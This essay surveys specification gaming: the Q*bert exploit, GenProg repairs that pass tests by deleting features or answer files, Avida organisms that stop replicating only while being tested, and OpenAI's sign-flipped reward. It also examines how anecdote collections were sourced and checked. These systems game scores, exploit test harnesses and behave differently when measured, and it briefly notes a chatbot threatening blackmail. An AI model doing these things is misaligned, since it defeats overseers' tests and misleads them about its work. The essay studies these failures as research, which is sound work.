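The exploit was also unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, so the average is not typical of either the games where the exploit worked or those where it failed. The other two training runs in the main comparison averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. One fifth of the way through training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000.

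The Q\*bert agent scored points by hopping about on a level that had already ended. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. It is worthless as a way of playing the game, but it succeeded as a test of how well an algorithm can search for points, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed it among their contributions. They also noticed milder distortions in other games. Unlike some researchers, they had not capped the size of individual rewards, and their agents sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appeared, to collect points for killing them, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

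### Pausing Tetris

In these games, the designers knew what the score measured. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), Tom Murphy instead had a program work out the objective itself. He wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science, but the software was real and played several Nintendo Entertainment System games.

The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games tend to keep important facts, such as the score or the player's position, in fixed places. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing a game. A program then looked for bytes whose values tended to rise as he played, because he assumed that winning always means some number goes up.

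A single number in memory is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 although the player has advanced. Murphy's program therefore compared memory locations in order, as a dictionary compares letters. It compared the world number first and used the level number only to break a tie. It built many such orderings and gave more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording.

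A second program searched for button presses that increased these values. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console, so it could try many sequences of presses before committing to one. This worked well in Super Mario Bros., where the program even exploited a bug to help it do the task. The game counts any downward movement as stomping on an enemy, even one above Mario's head, and the program used the extra bounce to reach a platform.

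One program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so the program dropped pieces quickly without fitting them together and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program also paused when its character was in danger, once for about a thousand frames. Murphy thought that pausing probably counted as modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The orderings learned from Tetris also seem to have included frame counters, which rise whatever the player does. Murphy did not test this explanation. The program could pause because he had pressed the start button, which also pauses the game, to get through the menus in his recording.

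Pausing helped the program in Bubble Bobble, where it waited until its random search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, the program had no good moves left, and pausing preserved a position that was already lost. Murphy considered removing the start button from the program's options but didn't like simply banning it.

### Winning by crashing the opponents

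An agent that competes against other programs can also score by exploiting their faults. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament. The students' programs played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, with five in a row needed to win. Lehman and colleagues report that most entries used conventional search, but one used a neural network produced by evolution.

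The network's output passed through an exponential function, which let it choose squares at a very wide range of distances. Evolution favoured networks that immediately played a move extremely far away, because they won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

It doesn't take an extreme output to exhaust an opponent's memory. An exponential unit with an input of 11.5 outputs about 100,000. If an opponent stored the board as a square grid with one byte per square, a grid 100,000 squares on each side would need 10 billion bytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

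The network had won under the tournament's rules, and the flaw was in its opponents' code. But its opening move was poor play. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory to handle the move, and the network would have wasted its first turn.

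## How did programs exploit the tests and data used to judge them?

Some repairs that GenProg evolved for faulty software passed every test without fixing anything. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg in 2009. A user gives it a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg evolves variants of the program, scores them by the tests they pass and stops when a variant passes every test.

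As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg only deletes, copies or reorders code that the program already contains, on the assumption that the code needed for a repair is probably there somewhere. Most of its repairs change only one or two lines.

Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, describe a version that edits assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Its score is

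fitness = a × (old tests passed) + b × (bug tests passed)

The old tests cover what the program already does correctly, and the bug tests expose the fault. A program earns a points for each old test it passes and b points for each bug test, and b is generally larger than a. The programs typically came with five old tests and one bug test. If a is 1 and b is 10 (invented weights), the faulty program scores 5. A variant that fixes the bug but fails two of the old tests scores 13, so it will tend to leave many offspring even though it isn't a finished repair.

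However many tests a user writes, some program will pass them all and still be wrong on an untested input. Weimer's 2013 conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives an example from GenProg's earliest days. A small web server called nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature, which none of the five tests needed. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

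Le Goues and colleagues describe another web server, where GenProg fixed a vulnerability but disabled one kind of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 old requests, the share of answers that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that deleting a feature may be acceptable if the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. The value of a repair (U) therefore depends on who needs the program and when, while the test score (R) stays the same.

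### An empty list is never out of order

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests.

A sorting test can compare each item with the next and fail the program if any pair is in the wrong order. An empty list has no pairs, so it always passes. The test also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input. Checking only the number of items would not have been enough, because a program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would still have passed.

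A search like GenProg's can easily come across this solution, because deleting code is one of its basic operations and deletions in many places will stop a program from producing output. A real repair usually needs a particular change in a particular place.

The sorting story comes from Weimer's keynote slides. In the printed text for the keynote, Weimer promises only a frank discussion of mistakes, "time permitting". The collection by Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, Forrest and Schulte, cites the printed text for the story, but the story does not appear there.

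### Deleted answers, sleeping programs and useful crashes

The candidate that deleted the files of correct answers appeared while GenProg was repairing assembly code. According to Weimer's slides, it also output nothing. A test that only looks for differences between the output and the correct answers may find none when both are missing.

Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte and colleagues for this case. The cited paper describes conditions in which it could happen, but doesn't report it. The mutations had no safety checks, so a variant could run arbitrary code. The researchers therefore tested the variants inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one. The virtual machine does not protect an answer file stored inside it, where the variant can reach it.

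In another project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to stop infinite loops, which keep the processor busy. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time, such as the eight-second timeout that Schulte and colleagues used, catches both looping and sleeping programs.

It is less clear that the sleeping programs were gaming the score. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report that these programs passed any tests. Weimer lists them among the problems of containing the programs GenProg created, along with programs that sent so many emails that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam. Sleeping would earn points only on a badly written test, such as one that passes any program whose output lacks a particular error message.

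While repairing PHP, the software behind many websites, GenProg found that a program that always crashed would pass the tests. PHP's test harness and the code connecting it to GenProg had different ways of interpreting the number that indicates how a program ended. Weimer doesn't give the exact mistake, but the Unix convention suggests a possible cause. A program that finishes with error code 1 produces the number 256, and one that crashes with a memory fault can produce 11. Code written to handle only error codes divides by 256 and drops the remainder, which gives 1 for the ordinary error and 0, meaning success, for the crash.

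Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. His team also added a check, run before each search, that the original program compiled, passed the old tests and failed the tests for the bug. He compares GenProg to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing. A later talk by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) is titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

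Lehman and colleagues report that better fitness functions, or bans on certain behaviour, eventually led to real repairs in all three cases they describe. Tests are still the standard way to judge automatic repairs, including those by recent language models, some of which have also exploited test harnesses.

### Food and poison in turn

A score can also be correct even though a pattern in the data makes the task trivial. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied whether neural networks made of fairly separate modules would be less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones.

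Their simulated organisms had to learn which foods to eat. Each season had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. Each organism's network had one input for each food, and two more that signalled reward or punishment after the organism ate. The researchers chose at random which foods were poisonous in each lifetime, so that evolution could not build the answers into the network.

This closed one shortcut, but Lehman and colleagues report that another remained because the experiment always alternated food and poison. An organism could get almost every decision right by switching its response based on the last reward, without identifying what was in front of it.

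One rule that would do this is "eat, unless the last item brought a reward". The organism eats the first nutritious item and gets a reward, so it refuses the next item, which is poisonous. Refusing brings no reward, so it eats the item after that, which is nutritious. If the sequence starts with poison, the organism makes one mistake and then chooses correctly. The rule needs only a tendency to eat and a connection that lets the reward signal suppress that tendency.

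The best networks scored as though they had learned successfully, but they had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their inputs. They could not have been telling the foods apart, because an output cannot depend on an input that has no connection to it. By comparison, the best networks in the published experiments had a median of 82 connections, or about 35 when the fitness function penalised connections.

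The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order. In the published version, an organism meets each of the season's four foods once a day. The rule above would make the right decision about 54% of the time, averaged over the possible orders, which is slightly better than chance because two of the remaining three items are poisonous after a nutritious item at the start of the day. Eating everything or nothing scores 50%. The published networks reached a median of 78%, or 94% with the penalty on connections.

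The early networks fit the definition of specification gaming, with a high R and a low U, even though the score counted correct decisions accurately. They had never learned anything about the foods, so the researchers could not use them to study how a network forgets.

### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria's experiment used Avida, software in which short programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. The organisms receive numbers from their environment. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Discover* that the organisms replicate faster if they perform tasks with these numbers, such as adding them.

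Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms that replicated faster by performing tasks would confuse the results, so he tried to prevent this. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system killed the mutant.

According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that didn't replicate at all during the test passed. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers and to replicate quickly otherwise. The sorting test had the same weakness, since an empty list could pass it.

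Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Replication rates still rose, but by less. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. An organism that happened not to perform a task during the test survived, and could use the task to replicate faster afterwards.

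A simple model, which is not from Ofria's work, shows why this pays. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p on each occasion and the test covers one occasion. It survives the test with probability 1 − p, and its later gain is proportional to p, so its expected gain is proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is 0.09 when p is 0.1, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.09 again when p is 0.9. An organism that always performs the task is always caught, and one that never performs it gains nothing.

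A longer test would reduce the advantage without removing it. If the test covers k independent occasions, the expected gain is proportional to p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). With nine occasions the best p is 0.1, and the gain is about 0.04. The model is only a rough guide, partly because Ofria's system tested only mutants. Exact copies of a mutant that passed by chance were not retested, which would favour a higher p than the model predicts.

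Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, instead of relying on the separate test, and eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer benefit from behaving differently under test, because the system now measured the replication rate that Ofria wanted to hold constant.

Zimmer reported the beginning of this story in his article, 13 years before Lehman and colleagues published their account. In his simpler explanation of the motive, Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. Zimmer compares the result to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics.

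### A reward with the wrong sign

An ordinary coding error caused a failure at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers there gave an already trained language model further training, called fine-tuning, to continue book passages cheerfully. Human labellers read four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

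A model trained only on such a reward can drift into repetitive nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of writing. If r is the predicted human rating, K the distance from the original model and β the weight of the penalty, the training should have maximised

r − βK

During a reorganisation of the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The account fits two sign changes, one of which affected the whole expression and the other only the penalty. The first alone would give −r + βK, which rewards the model for abandoning natural language. With both, the penalty's sign is right again and the training maximises

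−r − βK

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would give the lowest possible ratings. The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent, and the researchers call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

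This case fits the literal definition of specification gaming, because the model did well on the objective in the code and terribly by its designers' standards, but the model had not found a loophole. In Feldt's brake simulation, a controller that stopped the aircraft smoothly could earn a good score, and the overflow let a disastrous controller earn one too. With the flipped sign, every cheerful continuation lost points, so no attempt at the intended task could succeed. The reward model correctly rated the explicit text as very bad, and the faulty code reversed that rating. The researchers had to correct the code, but they didn't need a different measure of cheerfulness.

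The same paper contains a result much closer to gaming. The researchers also trained models to summarise articles by having labellers choose the best summary. On news articles, one model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, yet the labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 29 of the 30 that the researchers checked. The code worked, but the labellers' choices were a poor proxy. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not judged the quality they wanted the model to learn, perhaps because copied text is quick to check.

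The sign error was still worth publishing because it showed that the part of the training that keeps text fluent can also keep harmful text fluent. A reversed reward therefore may not produce obvious gibberish, and an automatic check for broken language may not catch it. The researchers suggested a remedy based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. A similar control would have let any labeller who saw the model's output stop the training while the researchers slept.

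## Were these results really dismissed as bugs?

OpenAI's researchers described their sign error in the same paper as the experiment it ruined. According to Lehman and colleagues, most surprises of this kind in digital evolution were never published. They write that researchers often treat a surprise as an obstacle rather than a result, so they fix the bug, change the experiment and tell the story only to colleagues.

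The claim that these results were dismissed as bugs concerns both what the researchers first thought and what they did next. The table covers both for eight cases. Its last column gives the time from the experiment to the earliest known public account, which for some cases is the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues.

| Case and research aim | What gave it away | First explanation | Response | Delay before publication |
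|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures: evolve bodies that move | Probably watching them | No record | Changed the test and the physics code | None: 1994 paper |
| Moriarty's robot arm: reach a point in mid-air | Evolution took five times as long | No record | Watched the arm, found a dead motor | Apparently none: 1996 paper |
| Feldt's aircraft brake: evolve varied control programs | Near-perfect scores almost at once | A bug in the algorithm, then in the simulator | Began work on evolution as a testing tool | About 1 year for the lesson, up to 21 for the full story |
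| Tic-tac-toe network: win a class tournament | Opponents' programs crashed | No record | No record | Up to 21 years |
| Punch's carbon: find low-energy structures | All the atoms sat at one point | Each team blamed the other's software | Patched the model, later ended the project | Unknown: no date for the work |
| Ofria's organisms: study resistance to mutations | Replication rates rose again | No record | Changed the test repeatedly | Unknown: a magazine told part of it in 2005 |
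| GenProg's deleted answer files: repair programs | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly | No record | Inspected the programs, closed the loophole | At most 4 years, to a 2013 talk |
| CoastRunners boat: compare agents on racing games | No record | No record | Published it as a faulty reward | Unknown: no date for the run |

Only two of the eight accounts give the researchers' first explanation of the result, so for most of these cases nobody can now check whether the researchers initially suspected a bug. Their responses are better documented. Where there is a record, the researchers found out what the system was doing, so they didn't ignore the result. What they did next varied widely.

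The physicists working with Punch wanted a new form of carbon, and they gave up after the second exploit. Feldt was already working on software reliability, so a hidden fault interested him much more than it interested the physicists, and he made his overflow a research subject. Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers counted his work on evolution as a testing tool among the important early contributions to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to programming problems.

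Anyone working on virtual creatures could read about simulator faults long before 2018. Sims put his warning about energy leaks into the 1994 paper on his creatures. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001) describes attempts to recreate his results on ordinary PCs, and lists the deficiencies and pitfalls of off-the-shelf physics engines among its main subjects.

Six months before Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's December 2016 post on CoastRunners, he and his colleagues had described reward hacking, the category that the boat's behaviour fits, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Layzell's accidental radio was one of their examples. They answered the objection that each case is just one designer's mistake by arguing that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, and that researchers can study those causes. The post likewise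 treats the boat's behaviour as a sign of a wider problem, though amusing in itself. It gives no date for the run, so it isn't certain that the paper came before the observation.

### First guesses that were wrong

A few other stories do mention what the researchers first thought, and they didn't always suspect a bug. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a fitness function standard in geology that was based on how well the waves lined up. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters were delighted by the very high scores. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them as a solution. Schoenauer's team had at first believed the scores, which is riskier than suspecting a bug because people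 have less reason to inspect a result they believe.

Hodjat's team made the opposite mistake, suspecting a bug in the fitness calculation when their system had found a valid solution. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, nearly discarded a biological finding for the same reason. He was using Aevol, which simulates evolving genomes, to study organisms that could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours. When the researchers made the molecule a greater burden to produce, most populations soon lost the genes for it, but a few kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment.

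Frénoy found that in these populations the secretion genes overlapped with genes essential to metabolism. Both used the same stretch of DNA, read in different ways, so a mutation that stopped secretion would often destroy metabolism too. He had never heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that overlapping genes exist in nature and that biologists don't fully understand how selection acts on them.

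### Why the stories stayed out of print

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why such results went unpublished. First, surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a scientific paper. Second, the surprising behaviour was often irrelevant to the research question or made it harder to answer. Ofria, for example, wanted to know how organisms withstand mutations, and organisms that evaded his test did not help answer that. Third, papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this.

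The experiment with food and poison shows how the last convention can hide the reason for a design choice. Its published design presents the foods in random order. Someone who reads only that design could easily take the random order for a routine precaution and leave it out of a similar experiment.

These reasons are the judgement of experienced researchers, without a survey to support them. In one of their own stories, reviewers helped uncover a surprise. A team had submitted a paper based on Avida, the system Ofria used, and the reviewers noticed that some of the data fell into two separate groups. The team investigated and found that some populations had genomes of about 50 instructions, like their ancestor, while others had about twice as many.

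The cause was in how the organisms copied themselves. A loop copied the genome one instruction at a time and stopped when a check found that it had just copied the last one. In some organisms, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check ran only after every second instruction copied. In a genome of 51 instructions, the checks would come after 50 and 52 instructions, missing the end. The loop would then go through the genome again and stop after 102 instructions, because 102 is even, leaving the offspring with a genome twice as long.

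Readers can also judge the researchers unfairly in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. In one of their cases, an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system twice as good as designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met all the formal requirements, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. An optical engineer would hardly think to set a maximum thickness to rule out a lens that no one would ever propose, though the need for a limit seems obvious now.

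Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but people remember being surprised more easily than they remember what they first suspected. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four leading molecular biology laboratories. He reports in *How scientists think* that the scientists often could not remember the steps by which they had developed an idea, and that he came to rely on recordings of their weekly meetings instead of interviews or lab books. Feldt's story was about 20 years old when the collection appeared. A researcher who has long known that the simulator was at fault may sincerely remember having suspected it from the start.

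### How laboratory scientists explain surprises

Recordings made at the time avoid this problem. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings from three molecular biology laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions. For 196 of these, the scientists first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

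The scientists then followed up 154 of the 223 unexpected results, and 84 of them appeared again. They now gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these and methodological ones for 33. The share they explained by theory had risen from 12% to 61%. Interviews after the meetings suggested that the scientists were cautious at first mainly because they knew how common methodological errors are.

The same researchers then tested 32 volunteers on an invented medical question, whether a red pill made patients happy. The volunteers read a plausible, implausible or neutral account of how the pill might work, then saw data from 40 patients. When the account was plausible, strong evidence raised their belief in the pill by 2.03 points more than weak evidence did, on a five-point scale. The difference was only 1.27 points when the account was implausible. This gap between the accounts was statistically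 significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. Like the biologists, the volunteers discounted evidence that didn't fit the theory until there was more of it.

Dunbar's own analysis of four meetings in one laboratory gives a more favourable picture. The 22 expected findings led to 23 exchanges between group members, while the 18 unexpected findings led to 176. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the scientists' hypothesis, and eight of these led to new hypotheses. He saw little attempt to explain the surprises away. However, the sample was small, and he chose the laboratory because it produced many findings of both kinds. The larger study is therefore a better guide to how often scientists blame the method.

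Dunbar also found that scientists ignored a surprise if it came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one made to get the experiment to work, rather than a core belief of their field. Many simulator exploits fit this description. The robots in NERO walked up walls while the game was still in development, which contradicted the assumption that the physics software worked.

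Scientists who blame the method usually first suspect the part they control. For *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) observed two materials science laboratories over two years. During 36 visits of about two hours each, they saw 38 failures in producing data. Only 5 led the scientist to look first for a cause outside their own control, such as a purchased instrument or a published procedure. One researcher spent more than six months trying to correct a new instrument, whose readings looked like those from contaminated material, before deciding to return it to the manufacturer.

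In Feldt's case too, the algorithm was suspected before the simulator. In Punch's collaboration the order was reversed, perhaps because each team had supplied only half of the system.

### The case for fixing the bug and moving on

Of the 154 surprises the biologists pursued, only 51, about a third, recurred and ended with a theoretical explanation, which suggests that suspecting the method is usually sensible. With a simulator exploit, the method really is at fault. Punch's carbon model had a flaw, and the atoms piled on one point gave the physicists no information about real carbon.

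Investigating every failure would also leave little time for anything else. The scientists Woo and Walsh observed ran into a problem about once every two hours. They never looked for the cause of some failures, because they thought finding it would not add to scientific understanding. Woo and Walsh labelled these failures "don't care" and found them more common in familiar tasks, where the scientists often had a fix ready.

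Amodei and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct reward hacking during ordinary development without much harm. For example, if an ad placement system had an obviously broken feedback loop, its operators would catch the fault in testing or replace the system after bad results, losing only some revenue. But they add that such faults can take a lot of engineering work to fix, and often go unnoticed when they are in a larger system.

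Researchers can safely move on from a bug only if their fix has worked. Ofria's organisms evaded his second test as well as his first, and Krcah's creatures exploited his corrected measure of jumping. Repeating the experiment helped the biologists separate chance errors from real effects, but it is less useful here because a faulty simulator can reward the same exploit in every run. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at what their simulated solutions are doing.

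Biologists have another safeguard, the positive control, which is a test on material that ought to give a known result. *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* (Baker and Dunbar, 1996) describes a meeting at which a student planned to look for an enzyme in animal tissue with a chemical probe. The head of the laboratory insisted that she also test the probe on cells it was known to bind to. Without that test, a blank result could have meant either that her hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed. A researcher who evolves jumping creatures could similarly first test the scoring on a motionless tower, which should get zero.

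A published warning doesn't always prevent the next team from having the same problem. Sims had explained in 1994 how he stopped tall creatures from gaining an advantage by falling over. Krcah, who built on that work, still began with a score that a tall tower could earn by standing still.

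## How were the stories collected, and how well were they checked?

Sims published his warning about simulators in 1994, but it could help only researchers who knew about the paper. Between February and April 2018, three collections made such cases much easier to find. One drew on stories requested from experimenters, while the other two drew mostly on existing accounts.

### Asking the experimenters

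Lehman and colleagues wanted to persuade biologists that evolution inside a computer could be as inventive as evolution in nature. Researchers often told anecdotes to make this case, but sceptics could easily dismiss stories passed on by word of mouth. Lehman's team therefore sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They chose a "greatest hits" selection of 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and made everyone who wrote a chosen submission a co-author of the paper. A journal version followed in 2020.

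As co-authors, contributors are answerable for their stories to colleagues who may have been there. The paper calls the collection fact-checked but doesn't explain how the checking was done, or whether anyone went back to old code or logs. Some stories come with a link to a video, but others have less supporting evidence. In one experiment, robots that competed for food lit up when they found it and then hid their light by driving behind the food. The only source given for the hiding is a personal communication.

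The paper sorts its stories into four categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted, as with Krcah's pole-vaulting creatures.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search exploited a fault in software or hardware, as with the robots that walked up walls in NERO.
- **Exceeded experimenter expectations:** the search found a valid solution that nobody had expected.
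- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembled something in nature, such as the parasites that appeared among self-copying programs in Tom Ray's Tierra.

The paper tells its stories under 27 headings, and only the 11 in the first two categories concern specification gaming. Citing the collection as 32 cases of gaming therefore overstates the number.

The boundaries between categories are also less clear than the headings suggest. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. The paper presents this as an elegant solution that exceeded expectations, which is fair if the aim was to complete that trail. But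 a fixed count would fail on a longer trail, so it would look like gaming to someone who wanted an organism that could follow any trail.

The "unintended debugging" category includes a case with no bug to exploit. Researchers had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, which let the arm hold and carry the box.

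Not everything in the collection is first-hand. Adrian Thompson is not among the authors, and the paper's brief account of his circuit overstates how narrow a temperature range it needed. Even experimenters' own stories can conflict with what they wrote elsewhere, as with the two explanations of why the Q\*bert agent could keep jumping to its death. A first-hand account may also give only one side of an event. William Punch is a co-author, but the paper doesn't name the physicists who ended their collaboration with him, so their view of the quarrel over the carbon model comes from his side.

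### A list built from other lists

Irpan (2018) gathered examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* as part of a longer argument about the difficulties of reinforcement learning. He asks readers to cite an example's original paper instead of his post. Readers can't do this for three of the stories, which he heard from other researchers. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web page that grew from an attempt to trace one famous AI story, quotes all three.

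In one case, an agent was learning to navigate a room. Positive rewards were hard to get, negative ones were plentiful, and walking out of bounds ended the run without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave as fast as it could. In another, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table in place. The arm hit the table hard enough to knock it over, which moved the target next to the end of the arm.

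The third was about a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. Its reward depended on how far the nail went in, and it punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan admits that these accounts are second-hand and that he had seen no videos of them, though he found them plausible.

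Victoria Krakovna, later the first author of DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, combined examples from Irpan, Branwen, Catherine Olsson and others into one spreadsheet. She announced it in April 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, with a public form for submitting more. The list began with 30 examples, and the form had brought in 20 more by the time she reviewed the project. She estimated that she had spent only about ten hours on it, because other people had done the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. She put them in a common format, clarified or shortened some summaries and decided which cases belonged.

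To be included, a case has to fit the definition of specification gaming and be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. The announcement describes the category as somewhat vague.

By April 2020, the list had around 60 examples, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has 62. Each entry has a title, a short description and the authors' names, usually with a link to the original source. The list also has columns for a video or picture and for whoever supplied the case.

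The last of these columns shows how much the collections overlap. Of the 62 entries, 14 list Lehman and colleagues as their source or credit, and 10 credit Branwen, so a story that appears in two collections may come from only one witness.

The links also vary in quality. Many lead to research papers or to the experimenters' own posts. The source for one entry is a tweet, which the list's contributor found through a Tumblr blog. The tweet's author had connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. Another entry describes an evolved image classifier that worked out the right labels from the files' locations on a hard drive. Its source is a comment beneath an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. Both stories may well be true,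 but a reader who follows these links can learn only who told them.

None of Irpan's three second-hand anecdotes appears in the 62-entry copy of Krakovna's list. The copy credits him with two cases, the upended Lego block and Thompson's circuit, and both are documented in papers. The list has a column for the original source, which favours stories that have one.

### When a list has to state the intention

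A later version of the list has 69 entries, including several from 2023. It survives in a third-party copy mistakenly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*. Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from specification gaming, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one. The original spreadsheet links to a separate list for it.

This version replaces the single description with separate entries for the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. The change is useful because the person compiling the list has to state how the measured score (R) differed from the intended value (U). For the boat, the intended goal was to win the race by moving along the track as quickly as possible, and the misspecified goal was to hit blocks placed along the track.

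But a compiler who has to fill in the intended goal may get it wrong. According to the list, Thompson's goal was to design a "connected digital circuit". In fact, Thompson had deliberately let the search ignore the rules of digital design, so the list makes a successful experiment look like a failure.

The new entries also apply the rule for inclusion loosely. One describes an image generator that wrote the words "five tigers" instead of drawing tigers, which is clearly specification gaming. Another reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a user, and lists the misspecified goal as producing the most likely next word. The threat was unwanted, but gaming also requires that the behavior score well on the specified goal, and the entry gives no evidence that it did.

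### The tanks that nobody can find

Branwen's page began with a story that many people in AI have heard. The US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly sorts photographs held back from training, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographer took the original pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

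The story was an obvious example for writers on AI safety, so Branwen looked for the original report. Branwen and several others searched for more than five years and found only secondary sources that cited one another.

The versions of the tank story disagree on most details. The photos with tanks were sunny in the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told in 1992, but in Neil Fraser's 1998 version the sunny photos were of empty woods. In Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to AI, the army used the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, blamed two rolls of film that somebody had developed differently. Other writers set the story in the Gulf War, with robot tanks that fired wildly on hazy days, or replaced some of the tanks with plywood cut-outs. In some versions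 the researchers find the mistake within hours, and in others it ruins a demonstration for the military.

People also garble true stories, so contradictions like these don't prove that nothing happened. The missing source is stronger evidence that nothing did. Branwen argues that the citations for a popular tale based on a real event usually lead back, after a few steps, to an obscure document that is recognisably the original. The citations for the tank story end with someone like Dreyfus, without reaching such a document.

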